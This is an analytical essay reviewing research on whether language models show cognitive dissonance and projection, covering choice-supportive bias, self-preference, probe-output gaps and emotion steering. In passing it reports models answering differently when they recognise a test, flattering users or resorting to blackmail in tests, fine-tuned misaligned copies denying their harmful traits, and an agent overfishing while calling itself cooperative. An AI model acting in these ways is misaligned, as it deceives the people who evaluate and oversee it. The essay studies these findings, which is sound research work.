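GPT-4o sometimes answers differently when it can recognise a test. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports that its answers to mental health questionnaires changed considerably when the questionnaire was recognisable. Its answers to a questionnaire about drinking changed little, or in the opposite direction. Knowing that a model can recognise a test is therefore not enough to predict which way its answers will move.

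The 2024 replication makes recall more plausible. Lehr and colleagues considered GPT-4o's large shift without choice atypical of people, and the additional shift with choice humanlike. The replication suggests the reverse, since it found no effect of choice on students' attitudes. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice therefore resembles the textbook account of people more than it resembles the students' behaviour. Eddie Harmon-Jones, a co-author of the GPT-4o study, is among those who dispute this reading of the replication. If he is right, choice may affect people's attitudes after all, and the model could have learned this effect from ordinary writing about people as well as from psychologists.

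Researchers could test for recall by disguising the procedure, for example by letting the model pick from several editing jobs, one of which is to improve a flattering profile of Putin. A larger shift after picking that job than after being assigned it would be harder to attribute to a remembered experiment. Researchers could not simply replace Putin with an invented politician, as Bose replaced familiar material with invented material, because the model would have no opinion of that politician for its essay to contradict, and dissonance theory would not predict the usual effect. Bose suggests another test that could be adapted for dissonance, in which the prompt names the wrong experiment. If the model's ratings then followed the name and not the task, they would reflect what it had learned about the named effect.

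## Other findings in models that are called dissonance

The GPT-4o essay experiments followed the procedure of a human dissonance study. Other researchers use the word "dissonance", or a similar explanation, for results that have little in common with that procedure or with one another.

| Phenomenon | What conflicts with what | What researchers measure | A similar case in people |
|---|---|---|---|
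| Defending an earlier answer | The model's first answer and either a second look at the question or advice from elsewhere | How often the model changes its answer | Standing by a choice after hearing an objection |
| Meeting contrary evidence | The model's stated position and a claim from an outside source | How far the stated position moves | Reading a study that contradicts one's opinion |
| A gap between probe and output | Information in the model's activations and the answer it gives | How often a probe is right when the answer is wrong | Saying something one knows to be false |

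### Defending an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, do not call their result dissonance, but they explain it by a drive for self-consistency, which is close to Festinger's idea. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, about the latitude of cities. One question was whether a place called Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After the model answered, a second message invited it to keep its answer or change it. The researchers varied three things:

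- The conversation either showed the model's first answer or had "xx" in its place.
- The message said that another language model had picked the same option, or the other one, or it concealed what that model had picked.
- The message gave the other model's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%.

The other model did not exist, so the researchers could make it say whatever they needed. They put 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations.

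Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible to it and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer if the message contained no advice. If the supposed adviser disagreed, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. This is a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it.

The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters "a" and "b". Measuring confidence repeatedly is difficult with people, because they remember their earlier rating. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

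Brehm's participants also came to favour what they had chosen, but his design could not separate the effect of choosing from the preferences that the choice revealed. Hiding the model's first answer in one condition largely solves this problem, because the first answer reflects the model's preferences equally in both conditions. Those preferences therefore can't explain the difference between the conditions.

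Kumaran and colleagues then tested three other explanations. One was that the model was just copying the visible letter without processing the question again. They asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of the planted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was not just copying.

Another possible explanation for the bias was that the model relies more on text in the context window than on knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model needed no stored knowledge. The bias was about as large as before. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

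Finally, they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2% of cases) or hidden (31.3%).

Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a drive for self-consistency. They also suggest that the model may treat its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it, which is closer to Bem's theory than to Festinger's. But the earlier answer came from knowledge the model still has, so seeing that answer again should add little. A different model's answer could add something, since that model might know about other cities. A careful reasoner would therefore give more weight to the other model's answer, and Gemma did the reverse. The bias is a departure from good reasoning, but we can't tell from this whether pressure towards consistency produced it.

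The finding that authorship mattered seems to contradict Cummins and colleagues, who found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings whether the model or the user had supplied it. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. An essay on Putin contains hundreds of words of argument, which can influence a rating no matter who wrote them, while the letter "b" has no argument and can influence the next answer only through what it indicates, such as which answer the model has already chosen. Latitudes also have correct values, whereas ratings of a leader on a 7-point scale do not.

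Another difference is that Cummins and colleagues tested whether a shift could occur without authorship, while Kumaran and colleagues tested whether authorship changed the size of an effect. Only the essay's place in the conversation indicated to GPT-4o who wrote it, while Gemma's prompt stated that the answer was someone else's. Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the materials. They could show a model a one-word verdict on Putin, or a paragraph of reasons for placing Ban Pa Sak at 25.3 degrees, and describe each as the model's own work or another's. If authorship mattered for the verdict but not for the paragraph, the arguments in the text would probably explain the discrepancy.

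**Training can reduce choice-supportive bias.** In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a related effect, in which a model credits the option it chose with more good features than it should. They think models learn this from ordinary text, where people usually give reasons in favour of their choices. They fine-tuned several models on examples that judge chosen and rejected options on the same features. In a memory task, the gap in good features attributed to the two options fell from 0.321 to −0.068 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.120 to 0.010 for GPT-4o.

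This is consistent with a learned habit that involves no discomfort, but it is not strong evidence for one, because training a model to be even-handed could suppress the bias whatever its origin.

### Which identity a model favours

Gemma favoured an answer when the conversation presented it as Gemma's own. A study of self-preference suggests that what a model treats as its own can depend almost entirely on the prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", beside each word. A model with no preference would favour its own name in about 50% of its choices.

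| How the researchers reached GPT-4o | Choices favouring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 98.4% |
| Programmers' interface, no identity given | 52.7% |
| Programmers' interface, told it was ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| Programmers' interface, told it was Gemini | 0.2% |

The researchers found the second result by accident when they tried to repeat the first. The website appears to give the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT. The API does not, and without that information GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself correctly. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

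The preference therefore follows the assigned identity, not the actual one. It even extended to Kingo, a model the researchers had made up. An exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed no clear preference when told it was ChatGPT. The assigned identity also affected judgements that might matter in practice. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a job applicant who praised GPT 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12.

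Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji argue that this is more than role-play, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect. But a model given that instruction could still be playing the role of an unbiased ChatGPT. Their better evidence is that both models they tested paired "me" with pleasant words even when nobody had given them an identity. The models could still have learned that association from human writing, in which people often describe themselves favourably.

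Self-preference in these experiments involves no conflict, so it is not itself dissonance. It matters for Aronson's version of the theory, in which people are troubled by actions that clash with their good opinion of themselves. An association between "me" and "good" might supply part of that opinion. To test the rest of the theory, researchers would have to get a model to do something it rates as incompetent or dishonest, then see whether it changes its rating of that action. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji themselves write that language models cannot experience dissonance or a drive to protect their identity as people do.

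### Meeting contrary evidence

Festinger expected people to avoid information that would increase their dissonance. Gemma did not resist contrary advice, and it gave that advice too much weight when its first answer was hidden.

Bayes's rule shows how large a reaction would be reasonable. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. If b is correct, the adviser had a 30% chance of picking a, and if a is correct, a 70% chance. The model's confidence in b should fall to

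(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would leave the model 37% confident in b, so it would switch to a. Supporting advice moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

Gemma often changed its hidden answer when an adviser disagreed, even when the message described the adviser's 50% accuracy as no better than chance. With such an adviser, it changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

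Kumaran and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models defer to others. Agreeableness does not fully explain the results, because an agreeable model should also overreact to support, and these models did not. A single drive for consistency would not produce both this sensitivity to objections and the reluctance to give up a visible answer, so the researchers propose two separate mechanisms.

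**Persuasion described as dissonance.** Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, apply Festinger's term to a model's response to contrary evidence. They used 12 health claims. Four were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. Four exaggerated something real, and four were reasonable but too absolute, such as the claim that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit over walking 7,500.

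Each of four models rated its agreement with each claim on a 7-point scale and then wrote a statement contradicting its own position. The researchers attributed that statement to a source and asked the model for a new rating. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4), and the evidence ranged from a small pilot study (level 1) to a large randomised trial (level 4).

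They call their measure of persuasion Trust Elasticity:

TE = d × (s₁ − s₀) / (a × e)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the ratings before and after, a is the level of the source and e is the level of the evidence. The factor d is +1 or −1, whichever makes a move towards the opposing statement positive. If a model moves from 6 to 4 after hearing from a Reddit user with a pilot study, TE is 2/1, or 2. The same move after a randomised trial from the World Health Organization gives 2/16, or 0.125. A high score means that weak evidence was enough to change the model's rating.

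The models mostly kept their positions on the clearly false claims, with average scores from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B. They shifted more on the other two kinds of claim, where scores were higher by an average of 0.26 for Llama and 0.12 for GPT-4o.

It is unclear what the concept of dissonance adds to these results. Qi and Lerman say a model can resolve dissonance by being persuaded, by moving further from the opposing statement (which they call backfire), or by not moving at all. These cover every possible outcome for a rating, so no result could show that dissonance was absent. Changing one's mind in response to a large trial may also be ordinary learning.

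Backfire would be more distinctive, since it resembles people defending a threatened belief. The paper's main text reports no consistent backfire. Its appendix describes strong backfire in several places, including Llama's responses on stretching before exercise, but the scores listed for that topic show persuasion.

Qi and Lerman also looked for a link between persuasion and uncertainty in Qwen and Llama, the two models whose output probabilities they could see. In Qwen, the size of TE had a correlation of 0.18 with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty implied by its probabilities for the seven possible ratings. In Llama that correlation was only 0.04, but the size of TE had a correlation of 0.19 with the change in the model's uncertainty between the two ratings. These links are weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the size of TE in Qwen and 4% in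 Llama. The researchers describe them as associations, not causes, and found them using a different measure of uncertainty for each model.

In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) tried to create dissonance with contradictory prompts. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to generate roughly 200 scenarios containing some conflict and gave them to three models. A fourth model scored the answers on contradictions, coherence, the complexity of the justifications and sensitivity to small changes in context. By this measure, 86.0% of DeepSeek V3's answers showed low dissonance, as did 79.5% of Mixtral 8x22B's and 59.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Almost none showed high dissonance.

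The models often gave elaborate justifications, scoring above 2 out of 3, which Kundu and Goswami interpret as rationalisation that tempers the contradictions. But language models explain themselves at length about most things, and the study had no scenarios without a conflict for comparison. The scoring is also hard to interpret. A high score for internal consistency is supposed to mean a coherent answer, yet all three models scored below 0.25 out of 2, even though Kundu and Goswami classed most of the models' answers as low in dissonance. The rubric also doesn't measure discomfort or attitude change.

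### What a probe reads and what the model says

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) used the term differently in *Cognitive Dissonance: Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?* In their example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe trained on its activations rates "no" as more likely. Earlier researchers had compared this kind of mismatch to lying, on the grounds that the model "knows" the truth but outputs something else.

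Liu and colleagues tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with three sets of factual questions. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all of them, but the size of the advantage varied widely. For GPT-J it was less than a percentage point on one set (62.5% against 61.8%) and more than 20 points on another (71.0% against 50.4%). The researchers sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

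- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.
- *"Deception"*: the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong.

Only the last kind of disagreement resembles a person knowing one thing and saying another, and it was common in only one of the three sets. In most disagreements, either the probe's or the model's prediction was uncertain. The probes did better largely because they were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the answers were right. Averaging the probe's prediction with the model's often beat both, which would be surprising if the model simply represented the truth internally and output something else.

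The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had learned from many labelled questions and the models had seen none. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on such questions, its answers beat the probe on two of the three sets. They conclude that the two methods use different prediction pathways. Despite the paper's title, they do not cite Festinger, and their explanation does not involve a drive to remove the disagreement or any change in what the model later says.

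Later work has found much larger gaps between what probes detect and what models answer. Some of these gaps have an even simpler cause, a badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no". In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it was right 50% of the time. Yet when given a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time.

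The researchers then looked at the model's output probabilities just before it produced a word. By the same measure, the margin by which "yes" was more probable than "no" separated the two groups 89% of the time. The information had reached the output, but "yes" was more probable in every case, with a larger margin when the conclusion was valid.

Suppose the preference for "yes" averages 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. The model answers "yes" whenever the preference is above 0, so it always answers "yes". Moving the cut-off to 5 would make most of its answers right. A similar adjustment raised the real model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had about the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe had almost no advantage over the output probabilities.

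This counts against calling the gap dissonance. A bathroom scale that reads ten kilos too high has no correct reading inside it that conflicts with the display. Villuri and colleagues did find some information that only the probe could recover, for example in problems about following short paths on a grid, but it made up a small part of the gap in their main experiment.

Their distinction also helps interpret a result from another paper. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The paper calls this 53-point difference a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the first figure measures how well the probe ranks cases, regardless of the cut-off, while the second depends on where the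 cut-off is set, so a model could rank the cases almost perfectly and still miss half of the dangerous ones.

The paper also reports that methods for intervening on the model's internals did not correct its errors. If the information had little influence on the answers, that would be another reason not to call this dissonance, because in dissonance each of two conflicting cognitions puts pressure on the other.

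### Whether anything does the work of discomfort

Even in people, psychologists have not firmly established that discomfort causes the change in attitude. In language models, it is hard to find even a plausible candidate for a state that plays the role of discomfort.

Gemma's confidence fell when it received opposing advice, and the less confident it had been, the more readily it changed its answer. But Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of "a" and "b", which also determine which letter the model writes. A fall in confidence in the final answer is therefore a finer measurement of the change of answer, not a separate state that causes it. The same limitation applies to the uncertainty that Qi and Lerman calculated from the probabilities of the seven ratings.

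**Changing emotion representations.** Altering something inside a model and observing the effect would give better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with the emotion patterns they had found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 64 activities, from formatting tables to helping someone defraud the elderly, and had the model choose between pairs of them. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players.

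Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to score higher, and those that activated the "hostile" pattern tended to score lower. The researchers then steered the model by adding one pattern at a time to its activations while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that won half of its comparisons would win about 77% of them after gaining 212 points. Across 35 emotions, the patterns associated with higher scores also tended to raise scores when added.

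These patterns therefore affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the patterns also influence how often the model flatters users or resorts to blackmail in tests. This is good evidence that something in a model can play part of the causal role of an emotion. It is not evidence of dissonance, because no conflict between the model's own answers produced the patterns, and nobody tested whether resolving such a conflict would weaken them.

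Another difficulty is that a person's discomfort is supposed to last until something relieves it, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the assistant. They found that the patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. However, the model can look back at earlier text, so it could reconstruct such a state when needed. A counterpart to discomfort might therefore exist when the model rates Putin, even if nothing had persisted since it finished the essay.

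*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler steering experiment along a line between joy and anger. Three raters who did not know the steering direction agreed that the text became more joyful or angrier as intended. Steering towards joy left the writing fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. The experiment shows that steering can control the tone of a text, but not that the model has a state that helps to settle disagreements between beliefs.

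Reading such results as signs of emotion also faces a more general objection. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that a model uses emotion concepts to predict text, so changing those concepts should change the text even if they describe only characters. Evidence that an emotion belonged to the system would have to show a state that tracks the system's own history, and not just the emotions that human writing would lead us to expect. For dissonance, that history would have to include what the model had previously said or chosen.

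**Changing representations of conflict.** The experiment in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) comes closest to the right subject. It concerns models that answer questions from documents and should say so when the documents conflict. The researchers compared activations when documents conflicted with activations when the model could simply answer, and used the difference to steer the models. On 80 examples, half of them involving conflicts, steering partly controlled how models responded. The gains were smaller in models that already handled conflicts well.

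So a model can contain a usable signal that separates conflicting information from information that permits a straightforward answer. But the conflict is between documents, and the model is supposed to report it. In dissonance, the conflict involves a person's own beliefs or actions, and the person often resolves it without noticing. Reporting that two documents disagree need not involve any pressure to change an opinion.

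Engineers can also build a mechanism that responds to conflict. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict when a model's stored knowledge will clash with a document in its context window. When it predicts a clash, the software pushes the output towards the document, easing off as the output relies more on the document. They present this as an application of dissonance theory. As in Festinger's account, the correction weakens as the conflict eases. But the researchers added this feedback from outside the model, so their method does not show whether models develop such a mechanism in training.

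Matyas and colleagues had their simulated actors affirm an important personal value, as Steele had done with students. This reduced attitude change even in the Bem actor, which has no step for discomfort, but only when the value happened to fit the task. An intervention that psychologists designed to relieve a threat to the self can therefore work on a system that has no discomfort, so it is risky to infer discomfort from behaviour.

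Kumaran and colleagues' task would be a good place to look for a mediating state, because the bias is large and disappears when the answer comes from another model. Researchers could search Gemma's activations for a pattern that appears when advice contradicts the model's own visible answer, but not when it contradicts the same answer from another model. They could then weaken that pattern and count how often the model changes its answer. If the rate for visible answers rose from 39% towards the 85% for hidden ones, and the model still answered ordinary questions as well as before, the pattern would have part of the causal role that Festinger gave to discomfort. If the rate stayed the same, something else would be causing the model to keep its answers.

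## Whether language models project

Research on dissonance in models examines how a model treats its own earlier answers, while projection concerns its estimates of others. Defensive projection requires that the model have an unwelcome trait, deny having it, attribute it to others and get relief from doing so. Social projection requires only that the model's own answer or trait influence its estimates of others.

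### Having a trait and denying it

Robert Sears had to rely on fraternity members' ratings of one another to identify the stingy ones. Researchers can more easily establish that a model has a trait, because they can put it in the same situation hundreds of times and count what it does. They can also create the trait. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, on different kinds of harmful material, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. Such training often makes a model harmful on unrelated topics too. The researchers asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, and kept the most harmful reply to each question. Between 65% and 97% of those replies were harmful, depending on the copy.

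Each copy then read descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a harmful one and chose which it resembled more. The copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the harmful system in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security or legal material chose the well-behaved one every time. They also tended not to pick their own harmful replies as ones they would write. When asked which of two replies it would be more likely to write, the insecure-code copy picked its own over an alternative 97% of the time if its own was harmless and 14% of the time if it was harmful.

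These three copies had a trait and denied it, but Freud's concept also requires that the denial serve to avoid distress, and theirs may not have. The training may have changed how the copies answer questions without changing the self-description they had learned earlier. A preliminary analysis of activations fits this explanation. The pattern related to harmful behaviour was nearly independent of the pattern related to self-assessment. A defence should link the two, since a mind has to register a trait to keep it out of awareness. However, the patterns were also independent in the copies that admitted being harmful, so their independence does not explain why only some copies denied it.

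Ordinary models also describe themselves favourably. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports that 24 models scored an average of 77.5% for altruism when they described themselves and 65.6% when they had to act. However, overstating a virtue is not quite the same as denying a fault, and the two scores may not be on the same scale.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran nine behavioural tests on 12 models. One test measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model to predict its own rate and, separately, the rate for "capable AI agents in general". For harmful behaviours, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

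This looks like denial and attribution together. For it to be projection, a model's view of others would also have to depend on its own behaviour, and there is little sign of that. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour in different situations. Their predictions about AI agents in general matched that behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better (0.35). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models draw on a general theory of how AI assistants behave and add a favourable bias when the question is about them. Projection isn't needed to explain such a bias, just as it isn't needed to explain why many people think they drive better than average.

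Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones. This method also failed to predict behaviour where direct questions had failed, which suggests that deliberate concealment was not the reason. The result cannot rule out unconscious denial, because a respondent who is unaware of a trait would not count it.

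The correlations compare different situations, so they don't directly answer Sears's question, which was about differences between individuals. To answer it, researchers could check whether the models that misbehave most while denying it also expect the most misbehaviour from AI agents in general. They would probably need more than 12 models.

### Expecting others to agree

Early studies of attribution in models used the stories that Ross and colleagues wrote for their 1977 study. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave two of them to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, about 1,000 times each. In the story about a speeding fine, the model gave higher estimates of how many people would make a given choice when it made that choice itself. The effect was 1.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.95 in a large replication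 with people and 0.80 in the original study. As with the ratings of Putin, the model's figure is not directly comparable with those for people. The model also gave its choice and its estimate in the same reply, so whichever it wrote first was in the context window when it wrote the other.

Park and colleagues could not analyse the supermarket story because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, which left no second group to compare. Choi and colleagues had the same problem with four newer models. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 student characters chose the same option, so Choi and colleagues assigned choices to the models instead. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimates for an option were when that option had been assigned to the model.

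| Story | People in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term papers | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket interview | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Speeding fine | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space programme | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

(Choi and colleagues give the human gap for the space programme as 17.2 points, but that is the average of all four stories in the 1977 study.)

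Every model showed the false consensus effect in some stories, but which stories produced large gaps varied by model. Choi and colleagues suspect that the models learned the effect from human writing and that post-training weakened it by discouraging the models from taking sides.

A model may produce some of the larger gaps simply by giving the same estimate of agreement whichever option it supposedly chose. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of students would agree with it both when it had supposedly voted for individual papers and when it had supposedly voted for group papers. Always answering "60%" produces a gap of 60 − 40 = 20 points, regardless of what students want. GPT-4's answers about the space programme fit this pattern too. This still counts as a false consensus effect, since the definition requires only the gap, but it is weak evidence that the model used its own choice to estimate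 what others would choose.

The gaps also depended on what else was in the prompt. When Choi and colleagues added an argument against the assigned choice, Claude's gap in the supermarket story went from 25.5 points to −29.5, so it now tended to predict disagreement. Adding an unrelated argument raised Llama 2's gap in the same story from 1.0 to 37.0. If the estimates mainly followed the model's supposed choice, an unrelated argument should not have changed them so much.

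### One source for both answers

Assigning choices to a model leaves out its own opinion. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked for that opinion directly in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They gave 35 models 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and asked each model whether it agreed and whether most people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time.

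If the match between a model's own answers and its answers about what most people think were projection, it would be a very strong effect. But the answers can also match because the model learned both from human writing. Suppose most people who write about accountants describe them as good at mathematics. The model is then likely to answer "yes" both when asked whether accountants are good at mathematics and when asked whether most people think so, without either answer influencing the other.

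Krueger and Clement's test checks whether people overestimate support for their own views, but a language model could do this without projecting. If its training text overrepresented enthusiasts for remote work, the model might both favour remote work and overestimate how many people do. It would then show the truly false consensus effect even if its own opinion had no influence on the estimate.

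Researchers could separate the two explanations by training copies of one model to hold opposite traits:

1. Ask the original model what percentage of students prefer to work alone.
2. Train one copy on conversations in which the assistant prefers to work alone, and another on matching conversations in which it prefers teams. These conversations never mention what other people prefer.
3. Check that each copy has acquired its preference.
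4. Ask both copies for the percentage again, in new conversations that contain no earlier choice.

The copies have read the same things about students, so if they give the same estimate, their preferences have not affected it. A difference would come from the extra training, but not necessarily from projection. Hundreds of conversations about the pleasures of working alone might raise the estimate no matter who expresses the preference. Another pair of copies should therefore learn from conversations in which a fictional student expresses the same preferences. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

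| Whose preference the training text describes | Estimate after "alone" training | Estimate after "teams" training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| A fictional student's | 66% | 54% | 12 |

In this example, 12 of the 20 points come from the subject of the training text, and the other 8 depend on the preference being the model's own. Those 8 points would be evidence of social projection, and they would be more than Dawes's argument can justify. By his formula, someone who already knows what 1,000 students prefer should change the estimate by only about 0.1 points after learning one more answer, and a language model's training text contains the opinions of far more students than that.

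A test for defensive projection would need a model that has a fault and denies it. Researchers could train two copies of a model to flatter users and two to be blunt, and teach one copy in each pair to say that it never flatters anyone. All four would then rate how flattering some ambiguous replies from another chatbot were. Sears's results suggest that the copy that flatters users but denies it should give the highest ratings. If the copy that flatters users and admits it gives equally high ratings, the denial makes no difference.

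**Studies that come close.** In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson trained copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented reports and articles about how people use AI. The documents described the same tasks, but in one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. The copy trained on the exploitative set attributed bad intentions to users in 78% of harmless requests, while no other copy did so in more than 2%.

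The training also changed how this copy behaved. In one simulation, five agents share a lake and have to leave enough fish to breed. When the copy joined four ordinary agents, it caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while each of the others caught 10. None of the 15 groups lasted the planned 12 months. The copy had first learned a low opinion of people from the training, and the cheating followed. Someone who did not know how Kumar and colleagues had trained it might think it was projecting its own dishonesty onto others, so a match between a model's conduct and its view of others is not enough to show projection.

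One of their comparison models is more relevant, because they trained it on texts about AI systems that misbehave. Groups made up entirely of this model exhausted the lake in all 15 runs. When it joined ordinary agents, it often described its own catch as cooperative, although 10 of those 15 groups also failed. Yet it endorsed the claims about exploitative users only 7.8% of the time. It seems to have had a fault and sometimes played it down, without attributing that fault to people. This is weak evidence against projection, though the model might project more readily onto other AI systems than onto people.

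Weckauff and colleagues also had their harmful copies rate the other copies' replies. If the copies that denied being harmful were projecting, they should have judged the others more harshly than the copies that admitted it. Instead, the researchers report that all of them made the same error, rating harmless replies as too harmful and harmful ones as not harmful enough. Any uncertain judge who stays near the middle of the scale will make this error.

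### Errors of viewpoint

Egocentric errors, in which someone answers from their own viewpoint when asked about another person's, also look like projection. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models that can process images. Each picture showed a card with characters on it, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side. The models had to choose which of four options showed what the monkey sees. The answer counted as correct was "18", which is "81" upside down. On average, the models chose correctly 9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In 76% of their answers, they chose the characters as they appear in the picture.

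The scoring is questionable. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright, with the monkey facing its back. An opaque card would hide the characters from the monkey, and a transparent one would show them in mirror writing, not upside down. This makes little difference for "81", but a "q" looks like a "p" in a mirror and like a "b" upside down. One model answered "p", with the explanation that the monkey was looking from the opposite side, and the researchers marked it wrong. The main finding still holds, because the egocentric answers are wrong however one imagines the card.

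An error of this kind need not mean that the model attributes its own view to the monkey. In a further test, 24 models recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey sees something different, but when they only had to rotate the characters, they were right just 26.1% of the time. Models that were better at rotation also did better on the monkey task, while those that were better at recognising the difference in viewpoint did not do noticeably better. Wang and colleagues think the models also have trouble combining the two abilities. A model that can't work out what the monkey sees may fall back on the text in the picture.

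The picture is also the model's "own" view only because it is the input. Researchers could test this by telling the models that the picture shows what a second toy sees. If the models still answered "81" for the monkey, they would be repeating the input regardless of whose view it was. Even a true egocentric error about a card would concern a viewpoint, whereas projection concerns a trait, feeling or opinion.

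People make egocentric errors about knowledge too, for instance when they forget that others have not heard the news. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested models with a text game in which the model plays one of several characters who enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. When the model's teammate has to say what is in a container, the model can tell the teammate and take a penalty, or pass without one. If the model projected its own knowledge, it would pass even after someone had swapped the objects while the teammate was outside.

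Recent models mostly avoided this mistake. In one comparison, models that answered without writing out their reasoning made the right decision about a teammate's knowledge 89.3% of the time. In a related task, they tended to make the opposite mistake and tell teammates things the teammates already believed. They did much worse when they had to name the contents themselves. They should have passed when they had seen everything, and asked their teammate when they had left the room and might have missed a change. They made the right decision only 53.2% of the time, barely above the 50% they would have scored by always passing or always asking. When they could write out their reasoning, the best models reached human levels on both tasks.

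Ackerman did not test denial, but the result is relevant to it. A system must represent itself before it can exclude a trait from that representation. A model that fails to notice its own ignorance may just represent itself poorly, without any process that excludes the ignorance.

### Relief, projective tests and the "algorithmic unconscious"

None of these experiments measured anything that could serve as a proxy for relief. Some researchers have used projective tests to look for hidden feelings in models. Psychologists designed these tests to reveal what people cannot or will not say about themselves. In the Thematic Apperception Test, from the 1930s, a person looks at ambiguous pictures of people and tells a story about each. The psychologist assumes that the person already had feelings and conflicts outside their awareness before the test, and that they will attribute these to the characters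 because the pictures leave so much open.

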